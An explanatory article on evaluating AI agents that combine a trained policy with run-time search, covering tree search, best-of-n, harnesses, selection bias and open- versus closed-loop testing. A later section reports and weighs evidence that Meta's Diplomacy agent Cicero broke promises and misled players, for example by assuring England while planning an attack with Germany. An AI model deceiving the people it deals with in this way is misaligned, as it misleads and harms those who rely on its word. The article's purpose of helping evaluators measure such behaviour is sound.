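# Evaluating AI agents that combine a trained policy with run-time planning or search

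## The parts of an agent that plans at run time

An AI agent is a program that takes in a situation, picks an action and then responds to the situation that results. Many agents pick actions in two stages. A neural network trained beforehand proposes actions, then a separate procedure looks ahead at run time, compares some of the proposals and picks one. Programs for Go and chess work this way, and so do some robot controllers and driving systems. Products built on language models do something similar when the software around the model samples several answers and keeps one, or lets the model act, get the result and try again.

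The idea is older than modern neural networks. Deep Blue, which beat the human world chess champion in 1997, paired a huge search with scoring rules that human experts wrote by hand. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, instead searched using one trained network to propose moves and another to score positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned only from games against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) applied one version of the method, AlphaZero, to all three games.

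Testers can query such an agent's network alone or run the whole agent. Querying the network takes less compute, but the two tests can give quite different results. A report that mentions only "the model" is unclear about which one the testers ran, so it helps to have separate names for the parts.

### From policy to deployed agent

The *policy* is the trained part that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. AlphaGo Zero's policy takes a Go position as input and outputs 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model, and an action is the next fragment of text or, more coarsely, a whole reply or a command to a tool.

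The *value function* is a trained part that estimates how well a given situation will turn out. In AlphaGo Zero, the estimate is a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (the player to move will win), and the same network produces both this estimate and the move probabilities.

A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. AlphaZero's world model is the exact rules of the game, which programmers supplied. Its search uses them to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Its successor, MuZero, uses a trained network for all three (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The network's internal state does not have to reproduce the board and only has to support good predictions of the policy, the value and the reward. MuZero's search can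 therefore follow illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, and only its training keeps such branches from mattering. Because the network does not predict a board, an evaluator cannot check this world model by comparing a predicted board with the real one.

The *planner* is the run-time procedure that compares alternatives before the agent acts. It is usually ordinary code with a few settings, such as how many alternatives to try and how far ahead to look.

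The *deployed agent* is the policy, the planner, any other learned parts, the tools and the compute budget, running together as users encounter them. The compute budget is the amount of run-time compute, meaning computation used while acting, that the agent may use before it must commit to an action. The definition includes the budget because the same parts can choose a different action when they have more time.

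Mathematically, the whole agent is also a policy, because a planner turns situations into actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues, for example, speak of a "search policy". *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the learned network and the behaviour that planning induces. From here on, "policy" means only the trained part.

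### Tree search, step by step

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move, and each node is the position reached by the moves leading to it. The search makes many passes through the tree, each called a *visit* or, in many papers, a simulation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a pass into four phases.

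1. Selection. Starting from the root, the search picks a move by a fixed rule, goes to the position that follows, picks again, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds that position and stores the policy's probability for each move there.
3. Evaluation. The value function scores the new position.
4. Backup. The search carries the score back up the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every move on the way and folding the score into that move's average.

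Everything turns on the selection rule. At each position the search takes the move with the largest

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where

- s is the position and a is a move available there;
- Q(s,a) is the average of the scores that earlier passes brought back through that move, and starts at 0;
- P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the move;
- N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) the number of times the search has taken this move from it;
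- c is a constant that the designers set.

Q favours moves that have scored well so far in the search. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the search has examined too little. The bonus is larger for moves the policy rates highly, grows slowly as the search visits the position more often, and shrinks each time the search takes the move. The search's early choices therefore depend mainly on the policy, and its later ones on the scores. A larger c makes the policy's influence last longer.

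Implementations of the rule differ slightly. *AlphaDDA* (2021), a study of adjusting AlphaZero's playing strength, writes it in the form above, with N(s) as the visit count of the parent position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues instead add up the visits to the moves, which leaves out the visit that first evaluated the position. In MuZero, c rises slowly with the visit count, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

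In this example, a position has two moves, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, but lookahead favors B. Each pass through A returns −0.4, and each pass through B returns +0.3. In a real search these scores would shift as passes reached deeper positions, but they are fixed here to keep the arithmetic simple. The constant c is 1, and the root counts as having one visit before the search begins.

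| Pass | N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Visits to A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.28 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.47 | B | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | B | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | A | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.42 | B | 2 and 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.41 | B | 2 and 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.39 | B | 2 and 6 |

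On pass 2, for instance, A scores −0.4 + 0.8 × √2 / 2 = 0.17, while B, still unvisited, scores 0 + 0.2 × √2 / 1 = 0.28. By pass 5, A has gone unvisited long enough for its allowance to outweigh its bad average, so the search visits it again.

At the end the agent plays the move with the most visits, which is B, although its policy gave A four times the probability of B. With a single pass it would have played A. With 800 passes and the same scores, A would get only about 30 of them.

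Search can take much longer to correct the policy. Suppose the policy had given B a probability of only 0.01, and A had returned +0.2. B's allowance then grows so slowly that the search first tries B at around the 580th pass, and B needs nearly 1,200 passes in all to overtake A in visits. An agent with a budget of 50 passes would play A, and its tree would contain no evidence of a better move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues guarded against this during training by mixing random noise into the policy's probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any move.

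Actual budgets fall on both sides of such thresholds. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move in its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds. MuZero made 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Two other settings also affect which move the agent plays. AlphaGo Zero kept the relevant part of its tree after each move, so a move could start with visits from earlier searches. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it also chose moves at random in proportion to their visits, which in the example would mean playing A a quarter of the time. In evaluation games it always played the most-visited move.

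AlphaZero's games show the same overruling at a larger scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues recorded one search from a chess game against the conventional program Stockfish, after 100 passes and at intervals up to a million. The search explored one pawn move, c6, but AlphaZero then played a different pawn move, d5.

### Three other ways to plan

Tree search suits problems with a list of possible moves. A robot's motors can take any setting within a range, so planners for such problems usually sample possible actions instead. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) controls simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a dog, with actions of up to 39 numbers. The agent has a policy, a value function and a learned world model. The world model has an encoder that compresses the observation, a part that predicts the next compressed state and a part that predicts the reward.

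At every time step, the planner draws a batch of short action sequences, some from the policy and the rest from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess. The world model simulates each sequence. The planner scores a sequence by adding up the predicted rewards, with later ones counting for less, and then adding the value function's estimate for the final state. Without that estimate, the planner would ignore rewards beyond the few steps it simulates, typically three. It then shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored well and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again, using the old plan shifted forward by one step as its initial guess. The agent can also run without the planner, and Chang and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 both ways.

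Best-of-n is simpler and needs no world model. The policy produces n complete candidates, a judge scores each, and the agent returns the highest-scoring one. For a language model, the judge may be a network trained to predict human ratings, a second language model given a marking guide, or a program that runs software tests. Random search in a world model works the same way, with the value function and predicted rewards as the judge.

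Best-of-n works only if the policy produces at least one good answer and the judge picks a good one. With a perfect judge, the agent would succeed whenever at least one candidate was good. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so a pass@10 figure describes a best-of-10 agent with a perfect judge. Real judges make mistakes, and choosing the top score out of many also favours answers that the judge overrates. Pass@10 is also a poor guide to how well a product performs when it gives each user one answer. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question ten times and keeps the best reply is running best-of-10 by hand and acting as the judge.

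The last form is a language model in a *harness* (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a language model alone has no persistent loop and so is not yet an agent. The harness supplies the loop. It sends a prompt, carries out the action the model requests, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also lists failure recovery and the agent's budget among the harness decisions.

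Sources disagree on how little software counts as a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A script that sends one prompt and prints the reply does not meet them, but *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats a single call as the limiting case of an agent. The looser definition is safer for testing, since even that script fixes the instructions the model sees and the length of its answer. Anthropic distinguishes the agent's harness from an *evaluation* harness, the software that hands out test tasks and grades the results. It says that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the agent's harness and the model together.

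Some harnesses contain a full planner, such as one that starts several attempts in parallel and keeps the best. A plain loop has no such planner, and the harness simply carries out each action the model proposes. The agent can still try alternatives by acting in the environment. For example, it can edit a file, run the tests, read the failure and edit again. The environment takes the place of a world model, so there are no prediction errors, but the agent cannot undo a bad action unless the harness runs it in a copy of the environment.

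### Where the policy stops and the planner starts

The parts of AlphaZero are easy to tell apart. They are harder to separate in MuZero, because its training pushes the policy to match the move probabilities that the search produces. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the trained system to a single pass in Atari games, so that the policy alone chose the moves, it still played well. They suggested that the policy had absorbed much of the benefit of search.

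*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) deliberately blurs the line between policy and planner by training the network to do the planning itself. Before each real action, the agent takes a series of imaginary actions, typically 19, in a learned world model. It can follow a line of play, return to the start and try another, and it learns for itself how to do this. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the same learning algorithm solved 94.5 percent of levels with this setup and 56.7 percent without it.

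A network can also learn to plan without a world model to consult. Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, is useful for studying this because one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban directly from the board, with three rounds of internal computation per move. They set three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

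To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity, which could predict, square by square, where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box. These decoded routes grew outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. To test whether the routes influenced behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activity to encode the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random alterations of similar size led to the long route in about 30 percent of attempts for walking and 4 to 32 percent for boxes.

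The agent's ability to plan developed alongside its ability to benefit from extra compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 more rounds of internal computation, and the decoded plans improved round by round. When they repeated the test on snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, the snapshots whose plans were easier to decode also solved more additional levels with the five idle moves. That correlation alone is weak evidence, since many things improve together during training, and the interventions are more convincing. Most of the work concerns one puzzle and a network whose internal layout mirrors the puzzle's grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network learns to plan in a generic environment.

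Reasoning models pose the same puzzle. They are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. In that text, the model may try an approach, find a fault in it and switch to another, which resembles search. The reasoning also uses run-time compute, counted in tokens. But the policy generates both the reasoning and the answer, and no separate procedure compares the alternatives.

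In such cases, it is more useful for an evaluator to ask what an operator could change without another training run than to ask where the planning "really" happens. From here on, the configuration under test includes everything that someone can change at run time without retraining. This includes the number of visits, the constant c, the n in best-of-n, the judge, the prompts, the tools and the stopping rule.

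The rule also settles less obvious cases. The Sokoban network's tendency to plan is stored in its weights, so it is part of the policy, but the five idle moves are part of the configuration. A reasoning model's tendency to check its own work comes from training, so it is also part of the policy. The limit on the model's reasoning tokens, which a commercial high-compute mode may raise, is part of the configuration. A judge is a trained network, but it counts as configuration because an operator can replace it without changing the policy.

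Evaluators are perhaps most likely to overlook memory. Some harnesses let an agent keep notes between sessions, and those notes change its later behaviour without retraining. Under the rule, the notes are part of the configuration, so a test that starts with an empty memory evaluates a different agent from the one someone has been using for six months.

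## Why the trained policy's behaviour is not the agent's behaviour

Testing only the policy makes sense if the planner just makes the agent a little better at what the policy already does, since a policy that behaved well in tests would then give an agent that behaved well. The argument against relying on this assumption has three premises.

1. The planner often picks actions that the policy would not.
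2. The change is not always an improvement.
3. Separate tests of the parts do not reveal what the change will be.

If all three claims are true, good results for the policy don't show how the agent will behave, and an evaluator has to run the whole agent. The claim that planners override policies is nearly true by design, but the other two are easier to dispute.

### The planner often picks actions the policy would not

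A planner that always chose the same actions as its policy would waste compute. The theory of policy improvement explains why their choices should differ. Suppose V(s) is exactly the total reward a policy collects from situation s onwards. A new agent simulates each available action for one step, adds the reward to V of the situation that follows, and takes the action with the highest total. Its first action is at least as good as the policy's, provided the policy takes over afterwards. The same is true when the new agent chooses again in the next situation, and repeating the argument shows that it collects at least as much reward as the policy from every starting point. It collects strictly more from at least one starting point, unless the policy was already optimal.

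AlphaZero's training uses the difference between what its policy would play and what its search chooses. As in MuZero, training shifts the policy towards what the search found, and the next search starts from the better policy. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero as a "policy improvement operator".

Testing the policy alone is not enough, even when the policy learns to match the search. MuZero's good play in Atari games with a single pass seems to suggest otherwise, but the policy matches the search completely only when the search no longer finds anything to change. If that had happened in AlphaZero, there would have been no reason to keep searching in matches. The policy also learns to match a search of a particular size, in positions that came up during training, so the gap reopens when an operator allows more passes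 or an opponent steers the game into unusual positions.

Even rare disagreements between the policy and the search matter over a long task. If they agree on 95 percent of moves, independently from move to move, the chance that they agree on 100 moves in a row is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. After the first disagreement, the agent is in a position that its policy would not have reached, so the policy's own games become less and less representative of the agent's.

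Planners like TD-MPC2's draw most of their candidates from a separate distribution, so the agent can do things the policy could not have done. Best-of-n chooses only among the policy's own proposals, but this should not reassure an evaluator much, because those proposals can include things the policy does very rarely.

Say a language model gives a certain harmful answer to a prompt with probability 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who draws 300 answers, one at a time, misses it with probability 0.999^300, or 74 percent. A best-of-1,000 agent draws 1,000 answers for a single request, and the harmful one appears among them with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. What the user receives then depends on the scorer:

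- If the scorer always ranks the harmful answer highest, the agent returns it 63 percent of the time.
- If the scorer's ranking has nothing to do with whether an answer is harmful, the agent returns it once in 1,000 requests, exactly as often as the policy does.
- If the scorer always ranks it lowest, the user will in practice never see it.

Best-of-n can make a behaviour far more common or far rarer than it is in the policy, though never more than n times as common. Because of that limit, an evaluator could be 95 percent confident that a best-of-1,000 agent returns the harmful answer less than 1 percent of the time by drawing 300,000 answers from the policy and finding no harmful ones. Running the whole agent 300 times and finding none would give the same confidence, and also takes 300,000 answers. Only the policy result would still apply if the operator changed the scorer. Drawing just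 300 answers from the policy would be too few by a factor of 1,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same problem across many users. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that many queries have small but non-zero probabilities, including jailbreak attempts that the model almost always refuses. They worry that a test of a few thousand queries can miss behaviours that appear once a product answers billions a day. A best-of-n agent has a smaller version of this problem within a single user's request, because it samples n answers.

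The gap widens further when the agent chooses among candidates at every step of a task. If a plan has 20 steps and the policy takes the required step one time in ten, the policy alone completes the plan with probability 10^−20. An agent that draws 50 candidates from the same policy at each step, with a scorer that identifies the required one, completes it about 90 percent of the time.

### The change is not always an improvement

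The policy improvement argument assumed that V and the simulator were exact. Real agents choose using estimates, and choosing the highest of several estimates favours options whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the error in each estimate is independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, or by 2.51 with 100 options. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse.

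The options usually differ, so picking the one with the highest estimate helps, but the real gain is smaller than the estimated gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns systems that test revisions of themselves and keep the best, gives the average overstatement as (1 − h²)·σ·κ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, κ is the 1.54 or 2.51 above, and h² is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences. (A further term drops out if the selection uses fresh test data.) If real differences and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, h² is one half and σ is 1.41. On average, the option with the highest estimate out of ten then appears 2.18 better than the average option but is only 1.09 better. An evaluator who trusted the planner's scores would therefore report twice the true improvement.

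Measurement error is more misleading when a system keeps a revision only if it tests better than the current version. If a revision lowers performance by 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the revision passes the test about 16 percent of the time. When it passes, it appears on average to improve performance by about 0.5, so the measurement is off by about 1.5.

When some estimates are noisier than others, selection can make the outcome worse than no selection at all. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that always taking the highest estimate can be worse than the best possible rule by an unlimited factor, even if no estimate is biased. For example, an agent may know exactly that one option is worth 2, while its estimates of the others, all worth 0, have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one such alternative, the agent wrongly prefers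 it 2 percent of the time. With ten, it picks a worthless option 21 percent of the time, and with 100 it does so 90 percent of the time, because searching more options gives more chances for an error to exceed 2. The paper proposes adjusting each estimate according to how noisy it is. This requires knowing the noise, and standard tree search makes no such adjustment.

A planner can also choose badly when its model is accurate on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and calibrated, built from randomised data and checked on a separate sample. The option that the model rates best has no actual value, because the model is wrong only where data are sparse and the optimiser picks an option from there. A value function trained on games played without search has a similar weakness, because search applies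 it to positions that such games seldom contain.

#### How much looking ahead can help

There is a well-known limit on the damage that an inaccurate value function can do. Suppose an agent searches every possible course of action for h steps in an exact simulator, adds the value function's estimate for the final situation, takes the first action of the best course, and then plans again. Compared with perfect play, it loses at most

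2·γ^h·ε / (1 − γ)

where

- h is the number of steps it looks ahead;
- ε is the largest error the value function makes in any situation;
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.

The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate a bad course by ε and underrate a good one by ε. Both errors lie h steps in the future, so discounting multiplies them by γ^h. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted mistakes over an endless task gives the factor 1 / (1 − γ). *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states the limit for a single step of lookahead, and the general form follows because each extra step of exact simulation shrinks the value function's error by another factor of γ.

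The table uses ε = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1 at every step.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 (best possible total 10) | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 (best possible total 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 18.1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 12.1 |

How much lookahead helps therefore depends on how far into the future the task's rewards matter. For a long task, three steps of lookahead barely change the guarantee, which still depends almost entirely on the value function. These are worst cases, and typical losses are smaller. But the worst case is relevant because a planner tends to choose actions that lead to situations its value function overrates.

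All this assumes an exact simulator, which a Go program has and a robot with a learned world model does not. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a version of the limit for inexact simulators:

(2 / (1 − γ^H)) · [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H·ε_v]

H is the number of steps, ε_v the value function's error, and ε_p the loss from searching incompletely. C is the contribution of the simulator's errors, which build up over the simulated steps. (The denominator here, 1 − γ^H, is the one that applies to an agent that carries out all H steps before planning again.)

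Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε_v = 0.1 as before, the search is complete, and the simulator predicts the next situation wrongly with probability 0.001. At 50 steps, the value function contributes 0.06 to the bracket and the simulator contributes 3.9. The whole limit is then about 20 out of a possible 100, compared with 0.3 for an exact simulator, and at 100 steps it is still about 20. A simulator error of one in a thousand is therefore enough to stop deeper planning from improving the guarantee, so an evaluator cannot assume that a large planning budget makes up for flaws in the learned parts.

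#### When deeper search plays worse

Between 1980 and 1983, Beal, Nau and Pearl each published work on lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse moves in some games even though the simulator is exact. They studied artificial games and minimax search, which assumes that each player always makes their best move and passes the scores of the final positions back up the tree.

A simplified game shows how deeper search can make a program's verdicts less accurate. Each position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move, and in a won position exactly one move wins. The program judges the positions where its search stops, with independent errors at a rate of 10 percent. It should call a position lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, so one wrong verdict on either is enough to make a lost position look won. The error rate at the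 top is about 17 percent after two levels of search, about 27 percent after four, and roughly 35 to 38 percent after six, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Real games rarely behave like this. The toy game makes neighbouring positions unrelated, whereas in chess a position one move away from a winning position is usually similar to it. Nau found, as did Scheucher and Kaindl, that such similarity is enough to remove the pathology from minimax. In 2010, Nau and colleagues concluded that pathology is worst in games with many moves per turn, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and a coarse scoring function. They also found pathology in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

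Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for the same effect in the family of algorithms that AlphaZero belongs to. They tested UCT, an older form of tree search that has no policy to guide it and whose exploration bonus depends only on visit counts. In their artificial games, when the player to move can win, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability equal to a setting called the critical rate. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and compared how often searches of 10 to 100,000 passes found the right move.

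At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. In some games the search chose good moves with around 100 nodes in its tree and worse ones with 10,000. At 0.9 the effect depended on the number of moves and the size of the exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. One cause is that tree search averages the scores it finds. Deep in these games, the share of winning positions below a good move and below a bad move becomes almost the same, so the averages no longer show which move is better. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this can happen even if the search is given the true value of every position it reaches. Their proof requires an extreme exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 passes, but the effect appeared at much lower values in their experiments.

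It is uncertain how far this carries over to real agents. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess program Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, and 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled had rates above 0.9. But they did not show pathology in chess, and they leave real-world domains to future work. An AlphaZero-style policy also directs the search towards a few plausible moves, which probably reduces the over-exploration that causes trouble here. Strong Go programs are known to lose to opponents trained to beat them, but those failures have a different source. Still, Nguyen and Ramanujan's advice is easy to follow. They recommend plotting the quality of a search's decisions against its budget before deploying it, to check whether quality ever falls as the budget grows.

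### Tests of the parts do not reveal the change

An evaluator who accepts the argument so far might still hope to avoid running the whole agent by measuring how often the policy produces a bad output and how often the scorer makes mistakes, then combining the two rates.

The important cases are rare in both the policy's test and the scorer's test. In the earlier example, the harmful answer appears once in 1,000 samples, so a test of the scorer on 10,000 ordinary answers will contain about ten of that kind. A scorer that prefers all of them to a good answer, but judges everything else correctly, is 99.9 percent accurate. Yet a best-of-1,000 agent built from this policy and scorer returns the harmful answer 63 percent of the time. Someone who knew everything about the parts could calculate what the agent would do, but ordinary test scores do not contain enough information to do so.

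Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can forecast the results of a larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This helps estimate how often a rare output will turn up among the candidates, but not whether the scorer will choose it.

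Some behaviour arises only when an agent's parts are combined. The best-documented dispute about such behaviour concerns Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Players need allies but also have reasons to betray them, and no agreement is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games and scored 25.8 percent on average, against 12.4 percent for its opponents.

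Cicero combines a policy with a planner that often overrides it. The policy is trained on human games to predict what each player will do given the conversation so far. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the project's announcement, describes this policy as "relatively weak and highly exploitable" if used alone. If another player wrote that they were glad Cicero had agreed to leave Paris, the policy might leave Paris even if Cicero had never agreed to, because in its training data such messages followed real agreements. The planner fixes this by also weighing how good each set of orders would be for the player giving them, but this also lets Cicero break agreements it did make.

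Cicero's dialogue system also had a safeguard. Before each message, Cicero computed an "intent", the orders it planned to give and the orders it hoped its partner would give, and a language model wrote a message to fit. Bakhtin and colleagues say that conditioning messages on Cicero's real plan for the turn "maximizes Cicero's honesty". In tests of this component, experts judged 93 percent of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan.

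However, Cicero recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest intent. A message could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was sent and contradict the orders Cicero gave a few minutes later. Only a small term in the final choice of orders favoured keeping promises. Cicero picked the orders with the highest u + λ·log τ, where u is the value function's estimate, τ is the probability of those orders under the imitation policy, given the conversation, and λ is 0.003. If a promise made breaking it 1,000 times less probable under the imitation policy than keeping it, the penalty for breaking it would be 0.003 × log 1,000, or about 0.02. If u is on the same scale as the game's score, where all the players' shares add up to 1, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of slightly more than two percentage points.

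Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accused Cicero of deception based on its game transcripts. In their main example Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. They also describe Cicero breaking a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, after a technical fault caused a ten-minute absence, saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

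Meta's team had already explained broken promises differently. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, the team wrote that Cicero "may change its mind" about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy professional who worked with the team, told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it did not lie. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, since Cicero had planned the betrayal with Germany before it reassured England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a LessWrong post, points out that the change-of-mind reading is technically possible, because Cicero's intent could have changed between each message and the next, but its author thinks this an absurd way to understand deception.

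The published design does not fully support either side. Bakhtin and colleagues used the "truthful" subset of the data only to train the model that labelled messages with intents, whereas Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on it. The dialogue model learned from human messages in general, including lies. Intents also linked messages to Cicero's plans only for the current turn. For later turns they came from a model imitating human players, so Cicero had no plan that its promise to defend England if someone invaded could match or contradict. The intent mechanism did not apply to the story about the girlfriend, because that story did not concern orders.

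Meta's account has gaps too. A filter meant to remove messages that contradicted Cicero's intent caught only 65 percent of them on a test set, so Cicero probably sent some messages that did not match its plan. Another filter estimated how every player would respond to each candidate message and removed those that would lower Cicero's expected result. Bakhtin and colleagues added it because honest messages could reveal a planned attack to the victim. According to the supplement, this filter chooses messages that influence the partner's policy in Cicero's favour. So even if the language model had written only honest messages, Cicero would still have sent its victims only the ones that served its own interests.

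Much of the disagreement is about what each side means by lying. Meta's claim is about each message at the moment Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which does not require an intention in any component. Their definition is more useful to an evaluator, because an ally who loses territory to a broken promise loses it whether or not the promise was sincere when Cicero made it. But a few striking transcripts cannot show how common the behaviour was.

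*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its commitments in 24 new games with human players, who knew that a computer was taking part. The study compared the moves that players committed to in messages with their final orders, which tests the whole agent. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.5 percent of their messages to each other and 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero. The human players nonetheless marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other humans. Cicero won 20 of the games.

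On these figures, Cicero kept its word more often than the people it played, which fits Meta's description of it as "largely honest". But the figures are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. The software could compare a promised move with the one made, but it could not detect the betrayal of an alliance agreed in general terms, and the non-aggression agreement with Russia was roughly that sort of promise.

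## Accuracy of the learned parts and performance of the whole agent

Even if scores for the parts cannot predict an agent's rare behaviour, they might still be useful for ranking agents. Testing five world models on recorded data is much quicker than building five robots, and it is enough to rank the agents if those with more accurate parts usually perform better. Researchers have checked whether this holds for the world model's prediction error, the value function's error, and the agent's agreement with what people did in recordings.

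### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop test*, the tester replays a recording, notes what the agent would do at each moment, and compares that with what a person did or with what happened next. The agent's actions have no effect on the situations it meets. In a *closed-loop test*, which takes place in a simulator or in the real world, the agent's actions determine the situation it meets next.

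Small errors can compound in a closed loop. Suppose two driving policies learned to steer from recordings of people who kept to the middle of the lane. Policy A drifts 2 cm at each step. Its training data included almost no off-centre cars, so it also enlarges any existing offset by 20 percent at each step. Policy B drifts 5 cm at each step but halves any existing offset.

In an open-loop test, every step starts with the car back in the centre, as in the recording. A's error is always 2 cm and B's is always 5 cm, so A looks better. In a closed-loop test, each step starts where the last one ended.

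| Steps driven | Offset of A (cm) | Offset of B (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 52 | 10 |
| 13 | 97 | 10 |

If the car has 90 cm to spare on each side, A leaves its lane at the thirteenth step, while B never strays more than 10 cm. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) reports a real case of such drift. In open-loop tests at two intersections, a driving model always covered the full distance to its goal, but in closed-loop tests it covered 76 percent when going straight and 45 percent when turning right.

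Open-loop tests also penalise an agent that passes an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed on the right, even if both are safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that recorded traffic does not react to the agent, and that closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and the car's controller that recordings leave out.

### Accurate world models and poor plans

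A world model's accuracy is usually measured open-loop, as the gap between its predictions and recorded outcomes. Chang and colleagues tested whether this accuracy determines how much an agent gains from planning. They compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, a similar agent that normally acts without a planner and learns a world model only to improve its internal representation of situations. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and measured the difference in 17 simulated control tasks.

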